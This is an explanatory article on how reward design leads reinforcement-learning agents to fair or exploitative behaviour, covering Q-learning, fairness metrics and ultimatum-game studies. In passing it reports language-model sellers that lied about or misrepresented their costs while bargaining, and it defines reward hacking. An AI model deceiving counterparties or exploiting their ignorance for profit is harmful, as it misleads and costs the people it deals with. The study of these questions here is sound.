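# How reward design makes reinforcement-learned agents fair or exploitative

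## What counts as fair or exploitative behaviour in a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts, and a designer decides what earns it, such as points in a game, factory output or profit on a sale. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, Ding (2026) describes how the designer sets the goal and training finds the behaviour that achieves it. Difficulties arise when that behaviour affects others. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Reuel and Ma (2024) note that the reward usually tracks one objective, and that an agent can maximise it without regard for how particular people or groups fare.

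*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of bargaining between language models, describes a buyer who can get a kilogram of white rice on the open market for $2.00 and a seller who can sell it there for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $1.00 difference is the surplus, which the price divides between them. Each side's utility, or how good the outcome is for that side, is the difference between the price and its own reservation price. At a price p, the seller gains p − 1.00 and the buyer gains 2.00 − p.

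### The learning loop

Suppose the seller is an agent in training. At each step it observes a state (the shopper at the counter, the offers so far), picks an action (an asking price) and receives a reward, here its profit above $1.00, or zero if the shopper leaves. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training improves that rule. Because a choice now can affect sales later, the agent maximises a sum over time:

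r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a dollar earned two steps from now counts for 81 cents, while at γ = 0 only the present sale counts.

One family of methods learns what actions are worth. Q-learning, its classic member, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

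Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the size of the correction, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in that state. If the table values an asking price of $1.95 at 0.20, and a shopper pays it just before closing time, the agent gets a reward of 0.95 and no further reward follows. With α = 0.1, the entry rises to 0.20 + 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.275. Once the entries are accurate, the policy is to take the action with the highest entry. Ding sets out the conditions under which the entries converge on the true values, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. The proof also assumes that the environment's rules don't change, which is no longer true when the shopper is a learner too.

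Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula, often a neural network, that gives each action a probability. Training adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. A seller trained this way that asked for $1.95 and got it would ask for $1.95 slightly more often. Training a language model to bargain calls for a method like this, since no table could hold a row for every possible conversation.

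In self-play, a bargaining agent negotiates with a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The two copies can have different interests even though they share a policy. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, trained one model to play both buyer and seller, and in each bargain they rewarded it for the utility of whichever role it was playing.

### Four sales of the same bag

| Sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | False claim by the seller |
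|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | No |
| $1.95, honest | $0.95 | $0.05 | No |
| $1.95, after a lie about cost | $0.95 | $0.05 | Yes |
| $2.10 | $1.10 | −$0.10 | No |

The two gains add up to $1.00 in every row, so a reward equal to the combined gain is the same for every sale. A reward equal to the seller's profit is highest for the $2.10 sale, but it is the same for the honest and dishonest sales at $1.95.

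The rows differ in ways that neither reward measures. At $1.95 the outcome is unequal, but the buyer still does better than by walking away. At $2.10 the deal harms the buyer, who could have bought the same rice elsewhere for $2.00. A person might accept that price because they don't know the going rate, and a model might accept it because its policy is poor. For example, one of the sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained pushed its average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money by making a deal.

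Dishonesty is about how a seller gets a price, so it can occur at any of these prices. A seller may lie about its costs and still settle at $1.50, or charge $2.10 without saying anything false. In one exchange from the same study, a seller with a true floor of $1.29 offers $1.95 as a "fair price" and claims it is barely above cost. Dishonesty also comes in degrees. On the study's honesty scale of 0 to 4, an outright lie scores 0, a technically true but misleading statement scores 1, and keeping quiet about an inconvenient fact without lying scores 2.

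### Is the honest sale at $1.95 exploitative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, last substantially revised in 2022) defines exploiting someone, in the moral sense, as taking unfair advantage of them. It separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain and the complaint is that one of them gains too little. If the honest sale at $1.95 is exploitation at all, it is the mutually beneficial kind. The buyer is 5 cents better off than with no deal, but 45 cents worse off than with the deal at $1.50.

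An equal split of the surplus is a poor test of fairness, even though a split of 95 cents to 5 looks too lopsided to be fair. In a case from the entry, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million and the hiker takes 99.9 per cent of it, so by the equal-split test the hiker is exploiting the seller. Desperation raises what the victim would pay, which inflates the victim's gain on paper. Similarly, a hungry buyer with no other shop in reach might pay up to $5.00 for rice, and the "even" price would then be $3.00.

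Many philosophers therefore consider the buyer's circumstances as well as the division, but they apply different tests. Alan Wertheimer compares the price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is ignorant or under undue pressure. If rice sold for $2.00 in such a market, a buyer who paid $1.95 would have no complaint. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder consider whether the buyer's basic needs are met, so the same price could wrong a hungry buyer and be harmless to a comfortable one. Hillel Steiner asks why the buyer had no better offer, and he finds exploitation only where an earlier injustice is the reason. Nicholas Vrousalis does not require unfairness and looks instead for domination, in which one side uses its power over the other to enrich itself. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), Mikhail Valdman argues that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive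 benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse, so a seller whose customer could walk to the next shop would seem not to commit it.

A more recent article, *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that morally valid consent overrides the unfairness of a lopsided split, so wrongful exploitation requires defective consent. On that view, the two sales at $1.95 differ because the buyer who heard the truth agreed to a gain of 5 cents, while the buyer who relied on a false cost arguably did not give valid consent.

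It is also hard to see why the honest sale would be wrong. If the seller could have kept the rice without blame, and selling it left the buyer slightly better off, then selling it seems no worse than keeping it. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and most who write on exploitation doubt it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But those who reject it must explain why someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster deserves more blame than someone who stays at home and sells none.

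A learning agent's behaviour is exploitative when it gains at another party's expense by using that party's weakness, ignorance or lack of alternatives. This definition is based on conduct, which makes it more useful here than Benjamin Ferguson's, which requires that an exploiter gain unfairly and also believe, or be at fault for not believing, that the gain wrongs the other party. A Q-learning seller has a table of action values but no beliefs, so on Ferguson's account it could hardly exploit anyone, whatever it charged. Under the conduct-based definition, the price alone does not determine whether a sale is exploitative. A policy that charges $1.95 to shoppers who do not know the going rate, and $1.50 to those who do, is exploitative. If everyone pays $1.95 and could as easily buy next door, the split of gains is unequal but not exploitative.

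### Other meanings of "exploit"

Exploiting a gap in a chess opponent's defence isn't usually considered wrong, and reinforcement learning also uses the word "exploit" in neutral senses. The most common comes from the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where exploiting means taking the action that currently looks best and exploring means trying another to learn about it. A seller that has always sold at $1.50 exploits by asking for $1.50 again and explores by asking for $1.80. An agent faces this trade-off even when it is alone in its environment.

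Exploitability measures how much an opponent trained against a fixed policy can gain from it. Ding tested for it in two-player Atari games by freezing a trained agent and training an adversary to beat it. In a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the ideal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Exploitability describes how vulnerable an agent is, not whether it exploits others. A buyer that accepts any claim about costs is highly exploitable even if every seller it meets is honest, and a seller that lies to it may be very hard to exploit.

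Engineers also talk of an agent exploiting a faulty reward function, or "reward hacking", when it collects reward without doing what the designer intended. The rice seller would be reward hacking if its reward came from a sales ledger and it learned to enter sales that never took place. The sale at $2.10 is not reward hacking, because it earned the profit the designer asked for. Repairing the ledger would not help the buyer.

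### What the other party can do in return

If a reward omits a party's interest, the agent isn't rewarded for protecting it. In the Q-learning update above, r is the seller's profit, and no term includes the buyer's 10-cent loss at $2.10. If some buyers pay $2.10, the entry for that price rises, and a policy-gradient seller starts asking for it more often. Neither method is designed to harm buyers, but neither has a term that would hold the price down, and whether buyers are harmed depends on how they respond.

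A seller earns nothing by asking $2.10 from a buyer who refuses everything above $2.00, and if it keeps meeting such buyers it learns to ask no more than $2.00. These refusals prevent harm but not inequality, because a buyer who accepts any gain will accept a gain of 5 cents. To get a more equal split, the buyer must turn down deals that would leave it slightly better off, or buy elsewhere next time. Suppose a buyer returns every day as long as the price is $1.50 but never comes back after paying $1.95. With a discount factor of γ, the lower price earns the seller 0.50/(1 − γ) in discounted profit, while the higher price earns 0.95 once. The lower price earns more whenever γ is above about 0.47, and at γ = 0.9 it earns $5.00 against $0.95. If the buyer won't return at either price, $1.95 earns more at any discount factor.

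Simulations with Q-learning agents support some of this. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes work on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Strategies that led to failed deals disappeared first. The remaining strategies then moved towards either a fair division or a low offer that the other side accepted, so the power to reject offers did not rule out very unequal deals. Agents that gave more weight to past experience and future reward generally ended up fairer.

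Some parties can respond to unfair treatment only in ways weaker than refusal. Reuel and Ma give the example of a video platform whose recommendation algorithm promotes white creators over minority creators. The neglected creators can leave, and if enough do, the platform's content becomes more uniform and its viewers less satisfied. These effects may eventually lower the agent's reward, but only long after the recommendations that caused them, and a low discount factor would give them almost no weight.

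## How can the fairness of an outcome be measured?

When a reward leaves out some of the parties it affects, someone has to check separately how those parties fared. *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984), a technical report on computer networks, divides this check into two steps. An evaluator has to choose a quantity to compare, such as money, waiting time or points in a game, and then a formula that measures how evenly the parties share it.

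### Measures for a group of agents

Suppose three agents finish a game with rewards of 6, 3 and 3. For N agents with rewards x₁ to x_N, Jain's index is

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [ N (x₁² + … + x_N²) ]

Here the index is 12² / (3 × 54) = 0.89. If one agent takes all 12 points, it falls to 144 / (3 × 144) = 0.33. As long as no reward is negative, the index ranges from 1/N to 1. If k of the N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it equals k/N, so a group scores 0.33 when a third of its members share everything equally.

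The index ignores the size of the rewards. In *FairTest*, a method for testing teams of agents, Wang and Xie (2026) point out that (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) get the same score. The index can also fall when nobody loses. If three agents have 3 points each and one rises to 6, the score drops from 1 to 0.89. According to *How to measure efficiency?* (2007), the allocation with the best index may therefore leave room for someone to gain without anyone else losing, in which case it is not Pareto-optimal.

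Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because the index can give a perfect score when every agent does badly. Rewards of (−1, −1, −10) give 144 / 306 = 0.47, while (−10, −10, −10) gives 1, although no agent is better off in the second case and two are much worse off. Jain and colleagues required non-negative amounts and left open how to extend the index to negative ones, but researchers don't always follow that requirement. In one of the games that Wang and Xie tested, three predators chase a prey, and each receives minus its distance from the prey at every step. A score of 1 could mean that all three stayed close or that all three lost it. When some rewards are positive and others negative, the index can also fall outside its usual range. The sale of rice at $2.10 gave the seller $1.10 and the buyer −$0.10, for an index of 0.41, below the supposed minimum of 0.5 for two parties.

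The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

A Gini coefficient of zero means equality, and higher values mean more inequality. Jain's index runs in the opposite direction, so *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) uses one minus the Gini. Rewards of (6, 3, 3) give 12 / 72 = 0.17, and (12, 0, 0) gives 48 / 72 = 0.67. This formula can't exceed 1 − 1/N for non-negative rewards, so 0.67 is the worst possible score for three agents, although *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) gives the range as 0 to 1, as is common. The Gini also doesn't reflect how large the rewards are, so *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports it next to the total number of apples that agents eat in two foraging games.

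A simpler measure divides the smallest reward by the largest. It runs from 0 to 1 for non-negative rewards, and (6, 3, 3) scores 0.5. It ignores everyone in between, so (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5) both score 0.2. It also needs a rule for zeros, and that rule can determine the score. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) criticises versions that count only agents with a positive score. Those versions give (6, 6, 0) a score of 1 because they leave out the agent that got nothing. If nobody wins anything, the ratio is 0/0, which *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) sets to 1. A pair of agents that never wins the larger prize therefore counts as perfectly fair in that paper.

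The worst-off agent's reward is just the minimum of x₁ to x_N. It has no fixed range, and it registers misery, since (−10, −10, −10) scores −10. But (−1, −1, −10) also scores −10, because the measure ignores everyone except the agent at the bottom. The generalised Gini welfare function is a compromise. It sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest reward:

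W = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + w_N x₍N₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_N

One way to measure the fairness of an outcome is to take a weighted combination of the worst-off agent's reward and other terms. Reuel and Ma note that putting all the weight on the worst-off agent's reward makes the measure equal to that reward. Designers also use the weighted measure as a training objective.

A division is envy-free when no agent values another's share more than its own. If uᵢ(s) is the value of share s to agent i, this means uᵢ(own share) ≥ uᵢ(j's share) for every pair of agents i and j. A division either passes this test or fails it, though one can also count the envious pairs. The test works well for goods that people value differently. If one agent gets the rice and another gets the beans, neither envies the other as long as each prefers its own share, and nobody has to decide how much rice is worth how many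 beans. When everyone wants the same thing, such as points, only equal divisions pass, including one that gives everyone nothing.

| Measure | (6, 3, 3) | (12, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, −10) | (−10, −10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Smallest ÷ largest | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Envy-free | No | No | No | Yes |
| Worst-off reward | 3 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
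| Generalised Gini, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | −5.5 | −10 |

The measures can also disagree when every reward is positive. The rewards (7, 4, 1) and (8, 2, 2) both add up to 12, and both have a Gini coefficient of 0.33. The first is fairer by Jain's index (0.73 to 0.67), but the worst-off agent gets more under the second. Arithmetic can't settle which is fairer, because that depends on whether a point matters more to the agent at the bottom or to the one in the middle.

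### Gaps between groups

None of these measures uses any information about who the agents are. If the agents with low rewards all belong to one group, the scores are the same as if they were scattered at random. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare agents that have a protected attribute, one that should not put them at a disadvantage, with agents that lack it. Their example is a city where people drive some cars and AI drives the others, with human driving as the protected attribute. Demographic parity holds when two cars that differ only in who drives them have the same expected reward. To measure a departure from it, they sum the gap over all such matched pairs:

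D = Σ (expected reward with the attribute − expected reward without it)

The sum D can take any value, and the target is zero. But zero does not guarantee parity, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a slow human-driven car earns 4 and a slow AI-driven car earns 6, while a fast human-driven car earns 8 and a fast AI-driven car earns 6. The gaps are −2 and +2, so D = 0 even though neither pair is equal. Conditional statistical parity compares only agents that share a legitimate factor, such as speed, so it would reveal both gaps. Counterfactual fairness instead flips the attribute for the agents, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether each agent's expected reward changes.

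Gaps between groups don't measure inequality within them. The result also depends on which groups the evaluator chose to compare, since average outcomes can be equal across one demographic feature and unequal across another. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes an experiment that applied the Gini index to the average outcomes of demographic groups, separately for each of 38 demographic features.

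### Measures for a deal between two parties

A bargain comes with a natural starting point, which is what each side would have without a deal. John Nash proposed four conditions for a reasonable agreement:

- Symmetry: if the two sides are in the same position, they gain the same amount.
- Pareto efficiency: no other deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's utility in cents instead of dollars doesn't change the deal.
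- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the deal.

Only one outcome meets all four, and it is the one that maximises the product of the two gains. With a seller's reservation price v_S, a buyer's reservation price v_B and a price p, the product is (p − v_S)(v_B − p). Its slope is v_S + v_B − 2p, which is zero at

p* = (v_S + v_B) / 2

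This is the Nash bargaining solution for a sale in which each side's utility is money. For the bag of rice, with reservation prices of $1.00 and $2.00, the solution is a price of $1.50.

To compare a bag of rice with a car, Miceli-Barone and colleagues divide each side's gain by the surplus. The seller's normalised share is (p − v_S) / (v_B − v_S), and the buyer's is (v_B − p) / (v_B − v_S). They also define the seller's advantage as the seller's gain minus the buyer's:

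(p − v_S) − (v_B − p) = 2p − v_B − v_S

| Price | Seller's share | Buyer's share | Seller's advantage | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $0.00 | 0.25 |
| $1.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | $0.90 | 0.05 |
| $2.10 | 1.10 | −0.10 | $1.20 | −0.11 |

When both sides gain, each share lies between 0 and 1, and the seller's advantage divided by the surplus lies between −1 and 1. A value outside those limits means one side would have done better without the deal, so these measures can separate harm from inequality. However, they don't identify failed bargains. If the parties walk away, both gain nothing and the seller's advantage is zero, as it is after an even split. Evaluators who report the seller's advantage should therefore also report how often the parties reach a deal.

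### Over what period?

Suppose two agents take turns using a machine that only one of them can use each day, and a day's use is worth 10. On any single day the rewards are (10, 0) or (0, 10), and Jain's index is 0.5, the lowest possible for two agents. An evaluator who averages the daily scores reports 0.5, while one who first adds up each agent's rewards over two days gets (10, 10) and reports 1.

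Fairness in turn-taking should clearly be measured over many rounds, because an agent that waits in one round gets its turn in a later one. This works only when the same parties come back. If a rice seller charges one shopper $1.95 and the next $1.05, the average price is $1.50, but the first shopper has still paid 90 cents more than the second.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that fairness often depends on the history of a process and needs checking along the way as well as at the end. They distinguish long-term, periodic and anytime fairness, among others. The two agents taking turns with the machine would be fair at the end of every second day, but not at every moment. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past rewards less weight the older they are. This is a compromise between remembering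 everything, which can make learning infeasible over long periods, and ignoring who went without last time. If each day counts half as much as the day after it, steady turn-taking scores about 0.9 on Jain's index, and the score is still 0.5 if one agent never gives up the machine.

Totals also hide the order in which agents win. Suppose agents A, B and C compete for one prize a day. The sequences ABCABC and AABBCC give each agent two wins, so any measure based on totals scores both as equal. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore slide a window of N episodes along the record. In one of their measures, each window scores

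w × f / N²

where w is the number of episodes with a single winner and f is the number of different agents that reached the prize. The first sequence averages 1. The second averages 0.67, because every window of three days contains only two different winners.

They tested their measures on Q-learning agents racing for a prize that pays in full only if one agent arrives alone. With five agents, the ratio of the smallest total reward to the largest was 0.96, which looks close to ideal, but their main turn-taking score was only 0.06, compared with 0.24 for agents that moved at random. Random play also did well on the conventional measures, with a ratio of wins of 0.97 for two agents. A high fairness score therefore means little until it is compared with the score from random play.

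### Equal shares of what?

An outcome's fairness score can depend on which quantity is measured, as a calculation from Jain and colleagues shows. In their simplified model of a computer network, four users share the same path, and one may have three times as many data packets in transit as each of the others. All four wait equally long for a response, so Jain's index is 1 for response time, but it is 0.75 for the amount of data sent. Response time is the more relevant measure if the users are typing commands, and the amount of data sent is more relevant if they are moving large files.

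Reward is the easiest quantity to compare between learning agents because the training program already records it, but it may not match anyone's interests. Wang and Xie describe a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle. Under a score based on the robots' rewards, this would be unfair to the idle robot, but the actual harms they list are wasted capacity, concentrated workload and poorer service for stakeholders. If customers in one district wait longer as a result, fairness should be measured by their waiting times. An agent's total reward can also be a poor guide to what it did. In the pursuit game, a predator that trails behind for most of the chase and rejoins near the end can finish with a total close to the others', even though it took little part in the capture.

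Equal amounts are not always the goal either, since an even split may be unfair to a customer who pays twice as much as another. The usual remedy is to divide each agent's amount by its claim before applying the index. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) does this with each agent's contribution of data. If three agents contributed 2, 1 and 1, rewards of (6, 3, 3) become (3, 3, 3) and score 1, while the equal split (4, 4, 4) becomes (2, 4, 4) and scores 0.93. To account for needs, Jain and colleagues divide what each user gets by what the user asked for and cap the result at 1, since getting more than one wanted doesn't help.

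Dividing by contribution is a problem when an agent contributed nothing. The 2026 scheme sets that agent's ratio to zero, whatever it received. A free rider, which takes from a shared benefit without contributing, could therefore take half of everything and have the same ratio as an agent that got nothing. The scheme also assumes that every agent had a fair chance to contribute, which the index cannot check.

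### Harm compared with what?

Whether a party lost depends on what it would otherwise have had. Jain's index is sensitive to this baseline. Adding 100 points to each of the rewards (6, 3, 3) raises the score from 0.89 to above 0.999, although the gaps between the agents haven't changed. The baseline also determines whether the index can be used with negative rewards. If agents that got (−1, −1, −10) would each have got −12 on their own, their gains are 11, 11 and 2, and the index is 0.78. If they would each have got zero, all three lost, and the index shouldn't be used.

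For a sale, the obvious baseline is no deal, but that is ambiguous when the buyer doesn't know all her alternatives. Suppose a shopper pays $1.95 for rice, believing that it costs $2.00 everywhere else, when the shop next door sells it for $1.60. She gained 5 cents compared with the alternative she knew about, but lost 35 cents compared with the one she actually had. The second baseline seems better for judging harm, because under the first a seller could keep the harm from being counted by keeping shoppers ignorant.

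If a hungry buyer can reach no other shop, nearly any price counts as a gain under either baseline. Using Wertheimer's competitive-market price as the baseline avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate that price. A sensible report states the baseline and each party's gain or loss against it before giving a score for equality.

### Which measure to use, and what none of them can show

Reuel and Ma found that researchers often choose a definition of fairness without much justification, and that some definitions are mutually exclusive. The calculations above support a few rules. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient suit similar agents that share a non-negative quantity, if the evaluator also reports the total. Where agents can lose, the worst-off agent's reward or the generalised Gini is safer. The ratio of smallest to largest reward works for two agents, but with more it ignores everyone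 in between. Envy-freeness suits goods that people value differently, and the evaluator should report gaps between groups wherever a sensitive attribute might affect the result. If agents compete repeatedly for one prize, the evaluator also needs a measure of turn-taking. For bargains, the normalised shares and the rate of deals cover most of what matters.

Even a well-chosen measure describes only the result, not how the parties reached it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2.50 for rice and knows only that the seller's reservation price is between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer assumes the midpoint, $1.65, and offers about $2.08, which would split the surplus evenly. If the seller's true reservation price is $1.25, accepting gives it 66 per cent of the surplus, possibly without its having said anything about its costs.

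Judging fairness by prices alone can also make the misled party look like the exploiter. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five language models bargain without any extra training, and in some trials told only the seller both reservation prices. The informed sellers were misleading, with average honesty scores between 1.04 and 1.25 on the study's scale of 0 to 4, yet they got the worse deal. The seller's advantage, as a fraction of the surplus, ranged from −0.17 to −0.41 across the models, apparently because the sellers moved towards the uninformed buyers' opening prices.

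To find evidence of exploitation, an evaluator has to compare how an agent treats different counterparties. The counterfactual test of La Malfa and colleagues could be adapted to do this, with ignorance of the going rate as the attribute that varies. The evaluator would run the same sale with a buyer who knows the rate and with one who doesn't, then compare the prices. A higher price for the uninformed buyer would show that the seller profits from ignorance, but the evaluator would still have to read the conversation to learn whether the seller lied.

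## Can agents that seek only their own reward come to treat each other fairly?

Researchers usually study this question with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If the sum is 1 and the responder accepts an offer of p, the proposer keeps 1 − p. In many computer versions, the proposer chooses p and the responder simultaneously chooses q, the lowest offer it will accept. The deal goes through if p ≥ q.

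In ultimatum game experiments, most offers fall between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that responders refuse about half of offers below 20 per cent. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

Practice doesn't reliably move people towards the prediction either. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, analyse an experiment in which people in four countries played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the first round, proposers in every country most often demanded half of the money. By the tenth, the most common demand was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but had risen to 60 per cent in Israel and split between 55 and 60 per cent in Japan. In a market game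 with an equally lopsided prediction, players in all four countries reached the predicted outcome within ten rounds.

Any offer, including an even split, can be part of a Nash equilibrium if the responder refuses anything lower. Game theorists single out the minimal offer because a responder loses money by refusing a low offer once it is made, so the threat to refuse is hard to believe. But a Q-learning agent doesn't work out which threats are believable, and its past rewards may lead it to a different equilibrium.

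### What two Q-learners do

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, had two Q-learning agents play the game against each other. The agents swapped roles every round, and each had one Q-table for proposing and another for responding. The proposer could offer a low share (l), exactly half, or an overgenerous share (h), and the responder chose its threshold from the same three values. The state was the previous round's offer and threshold, so each table had nine states and 27 entries. Each agent's reward was only its own share of the money.

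In the main experiments, the learning rate α, which sets the size of each correction to the table, was 0.1, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The exploration rate was 0.01, so an agent acted at random about once in 100 rounds. The researchers let each pair play 100 million rounds before measuring its behaviour, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

The agents chose the fair options less often when the low offer was larger. When it was 10 per cent of the money, nearly all offers and thresholds ended up at half. At 25 per cent, about 80 per cent of choices were fair and the rest were low. At 45 per cent, fair and low choices were about equally common. The size of the overgenerous offer made little difference, because agents rarely chose it. A responder could in principle have extorted a larger share by holding out for 80 per cent, but thresholds that high made up less than 5 per cent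 of choices.

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the original study's fair share as about 85 per cent. This seems slightly high for two agents that swap roles, because the later paper uses a low offer of 30 per cent, while the original reports a fair share of about 80 per cent at a low offer of 25 per cent, falling as the low offer rises. The later paper also kept the roles fixed, and its own simulations start from about 85 per cent when the added reward for equality is weak. The 85 per cent figure may therefore come from the fixed-role version, though both figures are about four in five.

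That figure mostly reflects differences between pairs. Once two agents settle on even splits or low offers, random exploration rarely changes their behavior, so about four in five pairs end up dividing the money evenly and the rest stay with low offers.

Low offers are also less unfair than they look when agents swap roles. If both offer 30 per cent whenever they propose, each gets 70 per cent in one round and 30 per cent in the next, the same total as two even splits. Fixed roles are a harder test because the same responder gets 30 per cent every time. Zheng and colleagues also tested fixed roles and found much the same pattern, so the agents weren't sharing fairly just because they took turns.

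### How refusals raise the offer

Early in training, responders abandon the 80 per cent threshold because proposers seldom meet it, and proposers then abandon the overgenerous offer because responders accept smaller ones. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every deal succeeds. Three combinations remain: a low offer with a low threshold, an offer of half with a threshold of half, and an offer of half with a low threshold.

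An even split doesn't last. A responder that is offered half gets the same reward whether the lowest offer it would accept is half or less, so it has no incentive to raise a low threshold. Eventually the proposer tries a low offer, finds that the responder accepts it, and keeps the extra money.

The responder can win the money back by refusing. Suppose that roles are fixed and the low offer is 0.3. With γ = 0.9, a reward repeated forever is worth ten times its size, so permanent low offers are worth 7 to the proposer and 3 to the responder, and permanent even splits are worth 5 to each. A dispute then runs as follows:

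1. The responder raises its threshold to half while the proposer is still offering 0.3. The deal fails and both get zero.
2. Both agents now look up a different row of their tables, the one for a low offer and a threshold of half.
3. If neither changes its action, each gets zero again. The update keeps 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the entry that each agent is acting on, so both entries fall by 1 per cent a round.
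4. An agent switches when its entry falls below the alternative in the same row. If the proposer switches first, it offers half, and the reward of 0.5 strengthens that choice. If the responder switches first, it goes back to accepting 0.3.

In *Decoding fairness*, the proposer usually yielded first. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) describe a similar contest between human players in *Learning (Not) To Yield*, and argue that repeated play becomes fair or unequal depending on which side yields first. If responders begin by accepting low offers, proposers don't need to learn to offer more.

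A simple calculation shows when holding out is worth the cost. A responder that refuses k times and then gets half forever does better than one that always accepts l if

γᵏ × 0.5 > l

By this calculation, a responder with γ = 0.9 can refuse up to 15 times and still gain overall when the low offer is 0.1, but only four times when it is 0.3. When the low offer is 0.45, a single refusal breaks even. This fits the finding that fair play became less common as the low offer rose. For an offer of 0.3, one refusal breaks even at γ = 0.6. Zheng and colleagues give an example with the same γ, and α = 0.12, in which fair and low play are equally likely. The exact match may be a coincidence, since the calculation leaves out the learning rate and exploration.

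### Why repetition and memory matter

A refusal costs the responder money now and can pay off only in later rounds, so the responder has to give those rounds enough weight. The proposer has to keep what it learned from earlier refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when either condition fails by comparing four combinations of learning rate and discount factor, with the low offer set at 0.3 and the exploration rate raised to 0.1.

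| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Even splits in most cases, low offers in the rest |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers and low thresholds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable play, with some even splits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Low thresholds, with offers close to random |

A low discount factor removes the responder's reason to hold out. At γ = 0.1, half the money in the next round is worth only 0.05 now, less than the 0.3 the responder would give up. With a high learning rate, each new result nearly overwrites the stored value, so a proposer doesn't develop a steady preference for any offer.

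Repetition also matters in theoretical work that doesn't use Q-learning. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, model populations of proposers and responders in which more successful strategies spread. Proposers offer either half or a low share, and responders demand either half or a low share. If each pair plays only once, a population that makes and accepts low offers can resist a few fair newcomers, but a fair population can't resist a few unfair ones. If pairs play repeatedly and react to each other's last move, a fair population can resist unfair newcomers.

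Which strategy best protects fairness depends on how long a relationship is expected to last. If another round follows with probability δ, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Below a critical length, fairness is best protected when each side copies the other's last move. Above it, proposers should still copy, but responders should demand half regardless of the last offer. In Mandal and colleagues' model of long-run evolution, fairness stayed high below the critical length, which suggests that fairness doesn't require ever-longer relationships.

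What an agent remembers also depends on what its state contains. In *Decoding fairness*, the proposer always knows the responder's last threshold, even after a deal. People in an ultimatum game usually don't have this information. Roth and Erev point out that a player who sees an offer refused can't tell which other offers the responder would have accepted. Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which the proposer's state was only its own last offer. When both agents were purely self-interested, fairness disappeared and play settled on low offers.

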